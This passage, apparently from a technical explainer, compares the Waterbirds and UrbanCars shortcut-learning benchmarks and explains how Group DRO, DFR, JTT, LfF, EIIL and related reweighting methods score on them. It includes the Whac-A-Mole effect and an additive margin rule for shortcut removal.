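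Some of the difference between the two ERM models probably comes from training. Li and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. Alavi used no group labels and took the network after 100 epochs. The choice of validation labels alone seems to matter little for ERM, because the BG+CoObj gap changed by less than a point when Li and colleagues selected models with labels for only one of the cues. Chance also contributes, since the two groups contain a total of 250 test images, which gives an accuracy of 28.4% a standard error of about three points.

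Both models use both shortcuts, but it is less clear which one matters more. The background has the larger gap in Li and colleagues' results but the smaller gap in Alavi's. Alavi also kept the car, scene and object as separate layers, so he could replace one without changing the others. Replacing the background changed 22.9% of his ERM model's predictions and replacing the object changed 18.0%, so by that measure the background matters more in his model too.

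### UrbanCars beside Waterbirds

| | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Source images | CUB-200-2011 (birds), Places (scenes) | Stanford Cars (cars), Places (scenes), LVIS (objects) |
| Shortcut cues | 1: background | 2: background and co-occurring object |
| Groups | 4 | 8 |
| Training images | 4,795 | 8,000 |
| Rarest group in training | Waterbirds on land: 56 images (1.2%) | Either type of car with both cues mismatched: about 10 images each (0.125%) |
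| Smallest test group | 642 images | 125 images |
| Main metric | Worst-group accuracy | BG, CoObj and BG+CoObj gaps |

Both datasets are collages, so researchers can change one part of an image and keep the rest. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use this to make pairs of images that differ only in one cue, and then trace the cue's influence through the layers of a network. They find that overwriting the network's internal values at the cue's position is enough to undo its effect on the prediction in early layers, but not in later ones, because the information has by then spread to other positions.

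The same construction makes the images unlike real photographs. Like Waterbirds, UrbanCars has artificial features such as mismatched lighting and cues that have only two values and lie outside the main object. The added object is also about the same size whether it is a cow or a fire hydrant, and it is always to the right of the car. A real photograph may also contain cues that nobody has thought to label.

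The two cues in UrbanCars are also artificially independent. Among its urban cars, a cow is as likely to appear in an alley as on a forest road. In real photographs, cows and country roads tend to go together, so a sedan on a country road would have a cow beside it more than 5% of the time. If the background and the object each still matched the car in 95% of images, both would be mismatched in more than 0.25% of images, and in up to 5% if they always agreed with each other. ERM does worst on images where both are mismatched, and these could be much more common in practice than in the UrbanCars training set.

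## How do reweighting and retraining methods work, and how do they score on Waterbirds?

ERM does badly on mismatched images in both datasets partly because these images contribute little to the average loss. Most correction methods give them more weight, either while training the whole network or while retraining part of it. This requires knowing or guessing which images are mismatched, and the methods differ mainly in how many group labels they need.

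### Group DRO: a group label for every training image

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) needs the most information. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss over all images with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The 56 waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the weight under ERM. Under Group DRO they can have all of it.

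Jumping from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and shifts the weights gradually. Each step draws a group at random, then an image from that group, and makes two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell$$

Here ℓ is the loss on the image, and η_q and η_θ are step sizes. Between the two updates, the algorithm rescales the group weights so that they add up to 1. Persistent differences in loss compound, so with η_q = 0.1, a group whose loss stays one unit above another's will have about 2.7 times the other's weight after ten draws from each, and 20 times after thirty.

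But a ResNet-50 can fit all 4,795 Waterbirds training images. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so Group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. On the CelebA faces, Group DRO with standard settings had the same worst-group test accuracy as ERM, 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as a general failure, although on Waterbirds Group DRO still scored 76.9% against ERM's 60.0%.

Strong regularisation keeps the network from fitting every training image, and the training objective then determines which images it gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value. ERM then did poorly on the rare groups, and its worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3%. Group DRO kept 97.5% training accuracy on its worst group and reached 84.6% in testing. With early stopping instead, worst-group test accuracy was 6.7% for ERM and 86.0% for Group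 DRO.

Even then, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a setting. With C = 2, which worked best in validation, this adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land, so training still gives more weight to the small group after the actual losses are equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. A wider search over settings produced the worst-group accuracy of 91.4% that later papers cite.

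The shifting weights account for only a small part of the 28-point gain over tuned ERM, which scored 63.7%. Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0%, a gain of 24 points, by drawing images from each group equally often and tuning the regularisation in the same way.

Labels for the whole training set may not be necessary either. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) trained a classifier to recognise the background from the labelled validation images, then used its probabilities in place of group labels. An image with a 70% chance of showing land counts 0.7 towards a land group and 0.3 towards a water group. This method, PG-DRO, scored 91.0%, and 89.2% with labels for only a twentieth of the validation set, about 60 images. In their own run, Group DRO with every label scored 90.7%.

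Both versions require someone to have identified the right shortcut. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any set of groups contains at least one group that is risky to leave out. If that group is missing, either ERM's solution is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution for them does worse than ERM on the missing group. This can happen with UrbanCars when researchers label only one of its two shortcuts.

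### DFR: labels for a small set, and a new last layer

Another simple baseline discards images until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds that leaves at most 4 × 56 = 224 training images, less than 5% of the data. The baseline still scores 89.1%, according to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). A network could hardly learn what birds look like from so few images, which suggests that the pretrained network already has most of the features it needs.

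Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method Kirichenko and colleagues propose, takes this further. A ResNet-50 turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features, and a last layer adds these up with learned weights to make the prediction. DFR works as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, using no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take a small set B with equal numbers from every group, and fit a new last layer to it.

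Writing z(x) for the features of image x, the new weights are

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \ell\big(w^\top z(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The penalty λ‖w‖₁ sets the weights of many features to exactly zero, which helps because there are more features than images. λ is the only setting to tune in the retraining. On Waterbirds, the retraining set comes from the validation images, with about 133 from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Worst-group accuracy rises from 74.9% for their ERM network to 92.9%.

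To check whether ERM learns to recognise the birds, the researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
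| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On grey backgrounds, the four networks score within two points of each other, including the one trained without any mismatched birds. That network's poor score on ordinary images therefore comes mostly from how it combines the features.

The network in the bottom row saw no scenery during fine-tuning, so it couldn't learn that water goes with waterbirds. Yet it did about as badly on ordinary images as a network trained with the 95% correlation. It probably still responds to scenery because of its pretraining, and fine-tuning on the grey images didn't teach it to ignore it. Some of ERM's errors on Waterbirds may likewise happen because the background distracts the network rather than because it learned a shortcut.

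Pretraining might also explain why the bird features are there, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with small networks trained from scratch. Each image had an easy digit on top and something harder below, like those on which Shah and colleagues had found extreme simplicity bias. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the lower half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but did less well with cars and trucks unless the training data contained a few mismatched images. ERM therefore often learns the core feature without using it, but can fail to learn it when a much simpler cue matches the label perfectly.

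The network may also lose some information before its last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) fits the new classifier to features selected from all layers and reports significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

DFR has an advantage over Group DRO because it trains on validation images, which Group DRO uses only for tuning. The validation set has about 133 images of waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. Jo and colleagues list 90.2% for a version of DFR that takes its balanced set from the training images. That version has fewer images of waterbirds on land to train on, and the network has already fitted the training images, so their features don't represent those of new images well.

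Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, avoid the second problem by holding back about a tenth of the training images from the initial training. Their method, GSR, fits the last layer to these held-back images and gives each one its own weight. Half of the labelled validation set guides the weights. For image i and group g, GSR calculates

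$$I_{i,g} = -\nabla L_g^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

where ∇ℓ_i and ∇L_g are the gradients of the image's loss and the group's validation loss with respect to the last layer, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the image would lower the group's loss. GSR scored 92.9%, the same as DFR, and 87.5% when Qiao and colleagues left out H. Flipping up to 40% of the labels in the held-back images made little difference, because the wrongly labelled ones ended up with weights near zero. That would not remove Waterbirds' own label errors, since the validation images contain the same mislabelled species.

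### JTT: labels only for tuning

Just Train Twice, or JTT, uses ERM's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs and collect the training images it gets wrong in an error set E. They then train a new network on all the images, with extra weight on those in E:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

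On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs of initial training worked well. If this training is too short, the network makes too many mistakes that have nothing to do with the background. If it is too long, the network makes hardly any mistakes.

JTT reached 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ERM in the same paper. Liu and colleagues' figures on the error set imply roughly this composition:

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Share of the error set |
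|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |

The error set catches nearly all the waterbirds on land, but more than half of it consists of waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to waterbirds being rare overall. Some of these images may also be the towhees and meadowlarks mislabelled as waterbirds, which would count as errors when the network correctly classified them as landbirds.

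Removing these images from the error set lowered JTT's score to 80.7%. But when Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, the score barely changed, at 86%. JTT seems to work by roughly balancing the groups, and it matters little which images it picks within each group.

Keeping JTT's error set fixed also helps. CVaR DRO, a related method that focuses at every step on the images with the highest loss, scored only 75.9%. When Liu and colleagues recalculated JTT's error set every ten epochs, its score fell to 77.1%. Updating the set every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, slightly better than with no updates.

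JTT needs no group labels for the training images, but Liu and colleagues tuned it by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation images. Without those validation labels, JTT loses most of its advantage.

### LfF and EIIL, and the order of learning

JTT assumes that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, so its early mistakes are mostly images where the shortcut fails. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning from Failure*, using coloured digits where each digit nearly always appeared in its own colour. Networks trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on a test set without the correlation, while networks trained without the correlation scored 96.4%. The correlation barely reduced accuracy when networks were trained to name the colour instead. It did harm only when the unwanted cue was easier to learn than the intended one.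 The loss then fell quickly to near zero on images that fit the correlation, but rose at first on images that didn't fit and fell only later.

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased towards easy images. If p is the probability that this network gives to the correct label, its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{biased}} = \frac{1 - p^{a}}{a}$$

where a is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual cross-entropy loss, this multiplies each image's gradient by p^a. With a = 0.7, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network mostly reinforces what it has already learned. The other network, which makes the final predictions, trains with cross-entropy and weights each image by

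$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the final network. The weight is close to 1 for an image that only the biased network gets wrong. Nam and colleagues did not include Waterbirds among their test datasets, and the usual score of 78.0% comes from Liu and colleagues.

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) turns the mistakes of an ERM network into group labels. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, freeze the network f and look for the split of the training images into two "environments" on which its confidence is most wrong. They multiply its output by a number w and choose the split that makes the loss change fastest around w = 1:

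$$\max_{\text{split}}\ \sum_{e=1}^{2} \left|\frac{\partial R_e(w \cdot f)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}$$

Here R_e is the loss in environment e. For a network that uses only the background, more confidence would lower the loss on matched images, and less confidence would lower it on mismatched ones. Putting matched and mismatched images in separate environments gives the largest total. The last step is to train a new network on the two environments with Group DRO or a similar method.

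Creager and colleagues prove that this split is the best one if the network relies only on the shortcut. An ERM network on Waterbirds uses both the bird and the background, so the guarantee does not apply, but one inferred environment still contained mostly matched images and the other mostly mismatched images. Ghosal and Li list a score of 78.7% for EIIL.

All three methods can fail if the network learns the core feature about as early as the shortcut, because its mistakes are then mainly hard or mislabelled images. Giving those images more weight doesn't correct the network's reliance on the shortcut. DFR works even if the network doesn't learn the shortcut first, as long as its learned representation includes the core feature.

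### The scores, by group labels used

The table gives the original paper's score where possible. "Fitting" means that the method trains part of a model on the group-labelled validation images, and "tuning" means that it uses them only to choose settings.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Worst-group accuracy | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All images | Tuning | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
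| Group DRO with altered images | All images | Tuning | 90.8% | Jo and colleagues |
| Equal sampling of groups | All images | Tuning | 88.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| DFR | None | Fitting and tuning | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| GSR | None | Fitting and tuning | 92.9% | Qiao and colleagues |
| PG-DRO | None | Fitting and tuning | 91.0% | Ghosal and Li |
| MARLA | None | Tuning | 90.7% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
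| AFR | None | Tuning | 90.4% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| JTT | None | Tuning | 86.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| EIIL | None | Tuning | 78.7% | Ghosal and Li |
| LfF | None | Tuning | 78.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| DPE | None | None | 91.0% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| MARLA | None | None | 90.1% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| SELF | None | None | 93.0% | Qiao and colleagues |
| SELF, rerun | None | None | 77.4% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
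| ERM | None | None | 74.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| ERM, rerun | None | None | 69.1% | Gourabathina and colleagues |

Several newer methods are variations on DFR. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on images that have a high loss. SELF retrains it on a set of images chosen by disagreement between models. MARLA, from Gourabathina and colleagues, keeps the old last layer and adds a small correction to it. The correction can use only the few directions in feature space along which images with a low probability for their true label vary most. Without this restriction, the score fell from 90.1% to 82.0%.

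Methods without group labels have largely caught up with methods that use them, though the balanced validation set helps them somewhat. Gourabathina and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the worse of the two classes, which on that set favours models that use the bird rather than the background.

The top scores are now too close to rank the methods. An accuracy of 92% on 642 waterbirds on land has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the 1.5-point gap between Group DRO and DFR could easily be chance. The spread of 0.2 points that Kirichenko and colleagues report for DFR doesn't include this sampling error, because it covers only repeated training runs on the same test images. Because some species are mislabelled, a classifier that recognised every bird would also score only about 93% on that group, and DFR, GSR and SELF already score about that.

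Reruns of the same method often differ by more than the leading methods differ from each other. SELF has scores of 93.0% and 77.4%, and the ERM baselines in these papers range from 60.0% to 74.9%, even excluding Sagawa and colleagues' 6.7% and 21.3%. Four later tables list 86.7% for JTT, but they all repeat Liu and colleagues' result, while Jo and colleagues list 83.8%. Group DRO and DFR still do clearly better than LfF and EIIL, by more than 12 points in the table. Comparing methods with closer scores would require the corrected labels and the same training set-up for every method.

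## What happens on UrbanCars when a method corrects only one shortcut?

Li and colleagues tested 26 methods on UrbanCars and ImageNet and found that reducing reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on another. They call this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. Waterbirds can't reveal this problem because the background is its only built-in shortcut, and labelling the backgrounds covers everything a method is supposed to correct. On UrbanCars, someone who labels the backgrounds might not notice that stop signs and cows also predict the type of car.

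### Labels for only one cue

To simulate incomplete labels, Li and colleagues gave four methods group labels for the background, the object, or both. One method, Group DRO, puts more weight on groups with a high loss. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size, and DFR fits a new last layer to a set balanced in this way. Domain-independent training fits a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cue on top of shared features. The validation images were labelled for the same cues as the training images.

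| Method | Labelled cues | In-distribution accuracy | BG gap | CoObj gap | BG+CoObj gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
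| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

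With background labels, Group DRO narrowed the BG gap from −15.3 to −4.2 points, but the CoObj gap widened from −11.2 to −26.9. With object labels, the CoObj gap almost disappeared, but the BG gap roughly doubled to −31.4. The other three methods also narrowed the gap for the labeled shortcut and widened the other, whichever labels they used. The effect was weakest for DFR with background labels, where the CoObj gap widened by 2.4 points, about the standard error of an accuracy measured on 250 images.

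When Group DRO had labels for only one shortcut, it mostly shifted errors from some groups of images to others. With background labels, its accuracy was higher than ERM's on images where only the background is mismatched (91.8% versus 82.3%), but lower on images where only the object is mismatched (69.1% versus 86.4%). If all groups count equally, average accuracy is between 74% and 75% for ERM and for Group DRO with either set of labels alone, and about 84% for Group DRO with both sets.

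Labels for one cue don't help with the other because Li and colleagues made the two cues independent. Suppose a method weights the training images so that half of each type of car appears on each type of background. The background then carries no information about the car, but the object still matches the car in 95% of the images on either background, so it predicts the car as well as before.

Labels for both cues largely solve this problem. On images with both cues mismatched, group DRO reaches 75.2% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for ERM, though its in-distribution accuracy is six points lower, at 91.6%. Its BG gap is narrower than ERM's (−10.9 versus −15.3) only because of this lower in-distribution accuracy. Subtracting each gap from the method's in-distribution accuracy gives 80.7% for group DRO and 82.3% for ERM, so group DRO is slightly less accurate when only the background is mismatched.

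Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the small size of some groups. With labels for one cue, there are four groups, and the smallest have about 200 images each, so subsampling keeps about 800 of the 8,000 training images. With labels for both cues, there are eight groups, and the smallest have about 10 images each, so subsampling keeps about 80. That is probably too few to learn the difference between sedans and pickup trucks, and in-distribution accuracy dropped to 71.1%.

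DFR's combined gap of −45.2 probably has a similar cause, because Li and colleagues fitted its last layer to a balanced subset of the training images. Alavi fitted it to the validation images, which include 125 from every group. The three gaps were then −4.8, −3.4 and −3.6, and in-distribution accuracy was 94.2%. His Group DRO model, trained with labels for both cues, also did better than the one in the table, with gaps of −6.8, −4.3 and −10.7 and an in-distribution accuracy of 95.0%.

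### Guessing the groups

JTT and EIIL infer the groups, so nobody has to know which cue to label. Both stop an ERM network early and use its mistakes to guess which images are mismatched. Li and colleagues stopped this reference model after one or two epochs. ERM alone had a BG gap of −15.3 and a CoObj gap of −11.2.

| Method | Reference model stopped after | In-distribution accuracy | BG gap | CoObj gap | BG+CoObj gap |
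|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 1 epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| EIIL | 1 epoch | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| JTT | 2 epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL | 2 epochs | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

After one epoch, both methods make the classifier rely less on the background but more on the object, and after two epochs the effect is reversed.

To find out why, Li and colleagues measured how often ERM's predictions agreed with each part of the image during training. They used the balanced validation set, where predictions would agree with a cue the model didn't use about 50% of the time. After one epoch, the predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of images, with the object on 60.6% and with the car on only 55.2%. After two epochs, agreement had dropped to 71.2% for the background, risen to about the same level for the object, and risen to 63.4% for the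 car.

A reference model that relies on the background makes most of its mistakes on images where the background doesn't match the car. In the extreme case, it uses only the background and misclassifies exactly the 400 training images with the wrong one. Li and colleagues had JTT count each mistake 100 times, so these images would count as 40,000 and the rest as 7,600. The background would then point to the wrong class in 84% of the weighted data, but the object would still match the car in 95%, so training would strongly favor using the object in the final network.

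This explains the results for one epoch well. It is less convincing for two epochs, when the network relied on the background and the object about equally. Its mistakes should then include similar numbers of both kinds of mismatched image, yet JTT and EIIL corrected only the object shortcut. Perhaps the final network relies on the background because it covers most of the image and is easier to learn, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

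Training JTT's reference model for longer didn't help either. With 40, 50 and 60 epochs, the settings that worked on Waterbirds, every gap stayed within 1.3 points of ERM's. By then the reference model has probably fitted nearly all the training data, so it makes too few mistakes to show which images are mismatched.

LfF trains its biased network alongside the final one, so there is no stopping point to choose. It still narrowed the BG gap to −11.6 and widened the CoObj gap to −18.4. Li and colleagues tried adding a second biased network, hoping each would pick up a different shortcut, but all three gaps were slightly wider than ERM's. DebiAN also trains the two networks together, and its results were almost the same as ERM's.

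The trade-off also depends on the training set-up. Alavi's EIIL also used a reference model from the first epoch, but its BG gap narrowed only from −8.3 to −7.2, and its CoObj gap was −10.1, the same as for his ERM model. He kept the network from the last epoch, whereas Li and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose when to stop training.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer and tested three shortcuts: watermarks, textures and backgrounds. The clearest example was EIIL, which increased the accuracy lost from adding a watermark from 25.4 to 33.5 points and the accuracy lost from changing the background from 5.2 to 6.4, although it did better on one of the two texture tests. The evidence for JTT, LfF and DebiAN is weak. Their accuracy losses changed by at most one point. The largest change was for LfF and DebiAN, which increased the accuracy gained on cartons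 from adding a watermark from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so this is a difference of three images.

Alavi also proves, for a case with two cues, that no method can determine from the training data alone which cue is the core feature and which is the shortcut. Suppose two people have the same training data but disagree about which cue is which. They want opposite answers for every image where the cues conflict, so a classifier's accuracy on those images by one person's labels and its accuracy by the other's always add up to 100%. JTT and EIIL get around this by assuming that a network learns the shortcut first. With two shortcuts, that assumption may reveal only the one the reference model uses.

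### Alavi's additive rule

Li and colleagues left a theory of the Whac-A-Mole effect to future work. Alavi bases one on the linear model that helped explain ERM's scores, with each cue's weight as its strength. For a group of images, the margin is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j\ \text{agrees}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{disagrees}} s_j$$

where s_core is the strength of the core feature and the sums run over the shortcuts still in use that agree or disagree with the label. The classifier gets the group right if M is greater than zero. Correcting a shortcut removes it from both sums.

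Take a core feature of strength 1, a background of strength 4 and an object of strength 2:

| Group | Margin with both shortcuts | Margin without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Background mismatched | 1 − 4 + 2 = −1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Object mismatched | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Both cues mismatched | 1 − 4 − 2 = −5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Removing the background lets the classifier correctly label images with a mismatched background, but it then misclassifies those where only the object is mismatched. It had labeled these correctly only because the background outweighed the misleading object. The object still influences the classifier as strongly as before, and the background no longer offsets it.

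In general, removing a shortcut of strength s makes the model stop classifying a group correctly if the shortcut agrees with the label there and the group's margin was positive but no larger than s. Removal can't reduce the lowest margin of any group, because that margin always belongs to the group where every remaining shortcut disagrees with the label, and removing one of those shortcuts can only raise it. Here it rises from −5 to −1.

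An image with a margin of −1 is still misclassified, so worst-group accuracy in this example is 0% both before and after the correction. The same happens in one of Alavi's examples, which has three shortcuts. Removing the strongest shortcut raises the lowest margin from −4.0 to −1.0, but the worst group is classified correctly only after the next strongest is also removed.

Real groups also contain easy and hard images. Suppose that the core feature has strength 1 in half of the cars and strength 3 in the other half, perhaps because some are easier to recognise. The same arithmetic then gives these accuracies:

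| Group | With both shortcuts | Without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 100% | 100% |
| Background mismatched | 50% | 100% |
| Object mismatched | 100% | 50% |
| Both cues mismatched | 0% | 50% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | **0%** | **50%** |

Accuracy with a mismatched object has fallen by half, so the CoObj gap is much wider, but worst-group accuracy has risen from 0% to 50%. A method can therefore widen the gap for one cue and still improve worst-group accuracy.

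The rule also implies that a method doesn't always have to correct every shortcut, because the classifier gets every group right once the core feature is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. With a core strength of 3, removing only the background would be enough, since the object's strength is 2, but removing only the object would not, since the background's strength is 4.

### What the rule assumes

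Alavi proves the rule for two idealised kinds of training. One is logistic regression with unlimited data, where the cues must be independent of each other for a given label. As in the analysis of ERM, a cue's strength is its weight ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the fraction of examples in which the cue matches the label. Strengths of 1, 4 and 2 correspond to cues that match the label about 73%, 98% and 88% of the time.

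In the other case, the model trains on clean data, where the core feature and the remaining shortcuts always match the label, and gradient descent reaches the widest possible margin between the classes. A cue's strength is then the square of its size in the input. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, strength in the first case reflects how predictive a cue is, while strength in this case is closer to how available it is.

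Both versions rest on further assumptions:

- The classifier is linear, and each cue has its own separate input.
- The two classes are equally common.
- The core feature is intact in the images being scored.
- The correction makes the cue completely random in every training image and leaves everything else unchanged.

UrbanCars has balanced classes and independent cues, but a ResNet-50 isn't linear and has to extract the cues from pixels. Corrections are also rarely complete. In a simulation where Alavi randomised the cue in half of the training images, only 35% of the predicted breakdowns occurred. But in his experiments with deep networks, most of the changes in accuracy went in the predicted direction.

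Alavi developed the rule for methods that edit images, but it should also apply to balancing by group labels. On UrbanCars, giving the four combinations of car and background equal weight makes the background random, while the object still matches the car 95% of the time, just as it would after a perfect edit. If a classifier has stopped using the background, its accuracy should depend only on whether the object matches. To check this, the table shows the accuracies implied by Li and colleagues' scores for training with background labels, with ERM for comparison.

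| Method | Both cues match | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | 97.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Domain-independent | 96.1% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Subsampling | 94.5% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |

Domain-independent training and subsampling fit the prediction closely. Changing the background makes a difference of less than one point when the object matches and less than two when it doesn't. Group DRO fits less well because it still uses the background to some extent, as the 30-point difference between its last two columns shows.

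### Does a wider gap mean more reliance?

Li and colleagues describe a wider gap as increased reliance on the other shortcut. Under the additive rule, however, a gap can widen even if the classifier relies on that shortcut no more than before, and the accuracies in the table are compatible with this. If the object's influence stays the same and the background's disappears, accuracy with a mismatched object should be between ERM's 28.4%, when the background is also mismatched, and 86.4%, when the background matches the car. The accuracies for all three methods are in that range.

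The result for subsampling with object labels is less clear. Its accuracy with a mismatched background was 32.9%, near the bottom of the corresponding range. The network may have relied more on the background, or it may have learned less about the cars from 800 images.

Alavi's JTT model allows a more direct test, because he could swap the objects in his images and count how many predictions changed. Swapping the object changed 13.7% of the JTT model's predictions, compared with 18.0% for his ERM model, which suggests that JTT made the network rely less on the object. The CoObj gap would usually be read as showing the opposite, because it widened from −10.1 with ERM to −16.4 with JTT. The BG gap narrowed from −8.3 to −1.2, and worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 71.2%.

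These figures are averages over three runs. JTT's CoObj gap had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across those runs, so it is not very certain that the gap widened. The rise in worst-group accuracy is far too large to be noise.

Li and colleagues' results show the same pattern. One gap narrowed and the other widened in 13 cases: the eight runs with labels for one cue, the four runs of JTT and EIIL in the table, and LfF. In all 13, accuracy on images with both cues mismatched was higher than ERM's roughly 28%. It ranged from 31% for subsampling with object labels to 70% for domain-independent training with background labels. Each figure averages two groups, so the worst-group accuracies are somewhat lower.

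The wider gap still does harm. In the training set, images with only the object mismatched are 19 times as common as images with both cues mismatched. Group DRO with background labels lost 17 points on the first kind and gained 11 on the second, and its in-distribution accuracy fell by 1.6 points. It would be a poor choice for someone whose images resemble the training set, but a better one for someone who expects the backgrounds to change.

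The single gaps, which are measured with only one shortcut mismatched, can also make a model look better than it is. For example, if a classifier adds up a core feature of strength 1 and two shortcuts of strength 0.8 each, mismatching one shortcut leaves a margin of 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1, and the classifier is still right. Mismatching both lowers the margin to 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, which makes it wrong. Someone who changed one shortcut at a time would see no errors and might conclude that the classifier used neither.

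### When the cues overlap

The assumption that each cue has a separate input may fail in large pretrained networks. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, on UrbanCars. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its features. With no correction, the classifier reached 38.7% worst-group accuracy.

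The researchers then tried PRISM, which uses a language model to list likely shortcuts for the given classes, describes them in text and removes the corresponding directions from CLIP's features. Worst-group accuracy fell to 3.2%. The language model received only the class names, so it was unlikely to list the objects pasted next to the cars. But even when the researchers supplied the two correct shortcuts themselves, worst-group accuracy was only 17.7%.

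Mertia and colleagues attribute this to the Whac-A-Mole effect. They found that the text directions for the background and the object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical). Removing one direction therefore also removes about a third of the other's squared length (0.58² ≈ 0.34), and the classifier can use the rest. Under the additive rule, removing one shortcut leaves the others unchanged.

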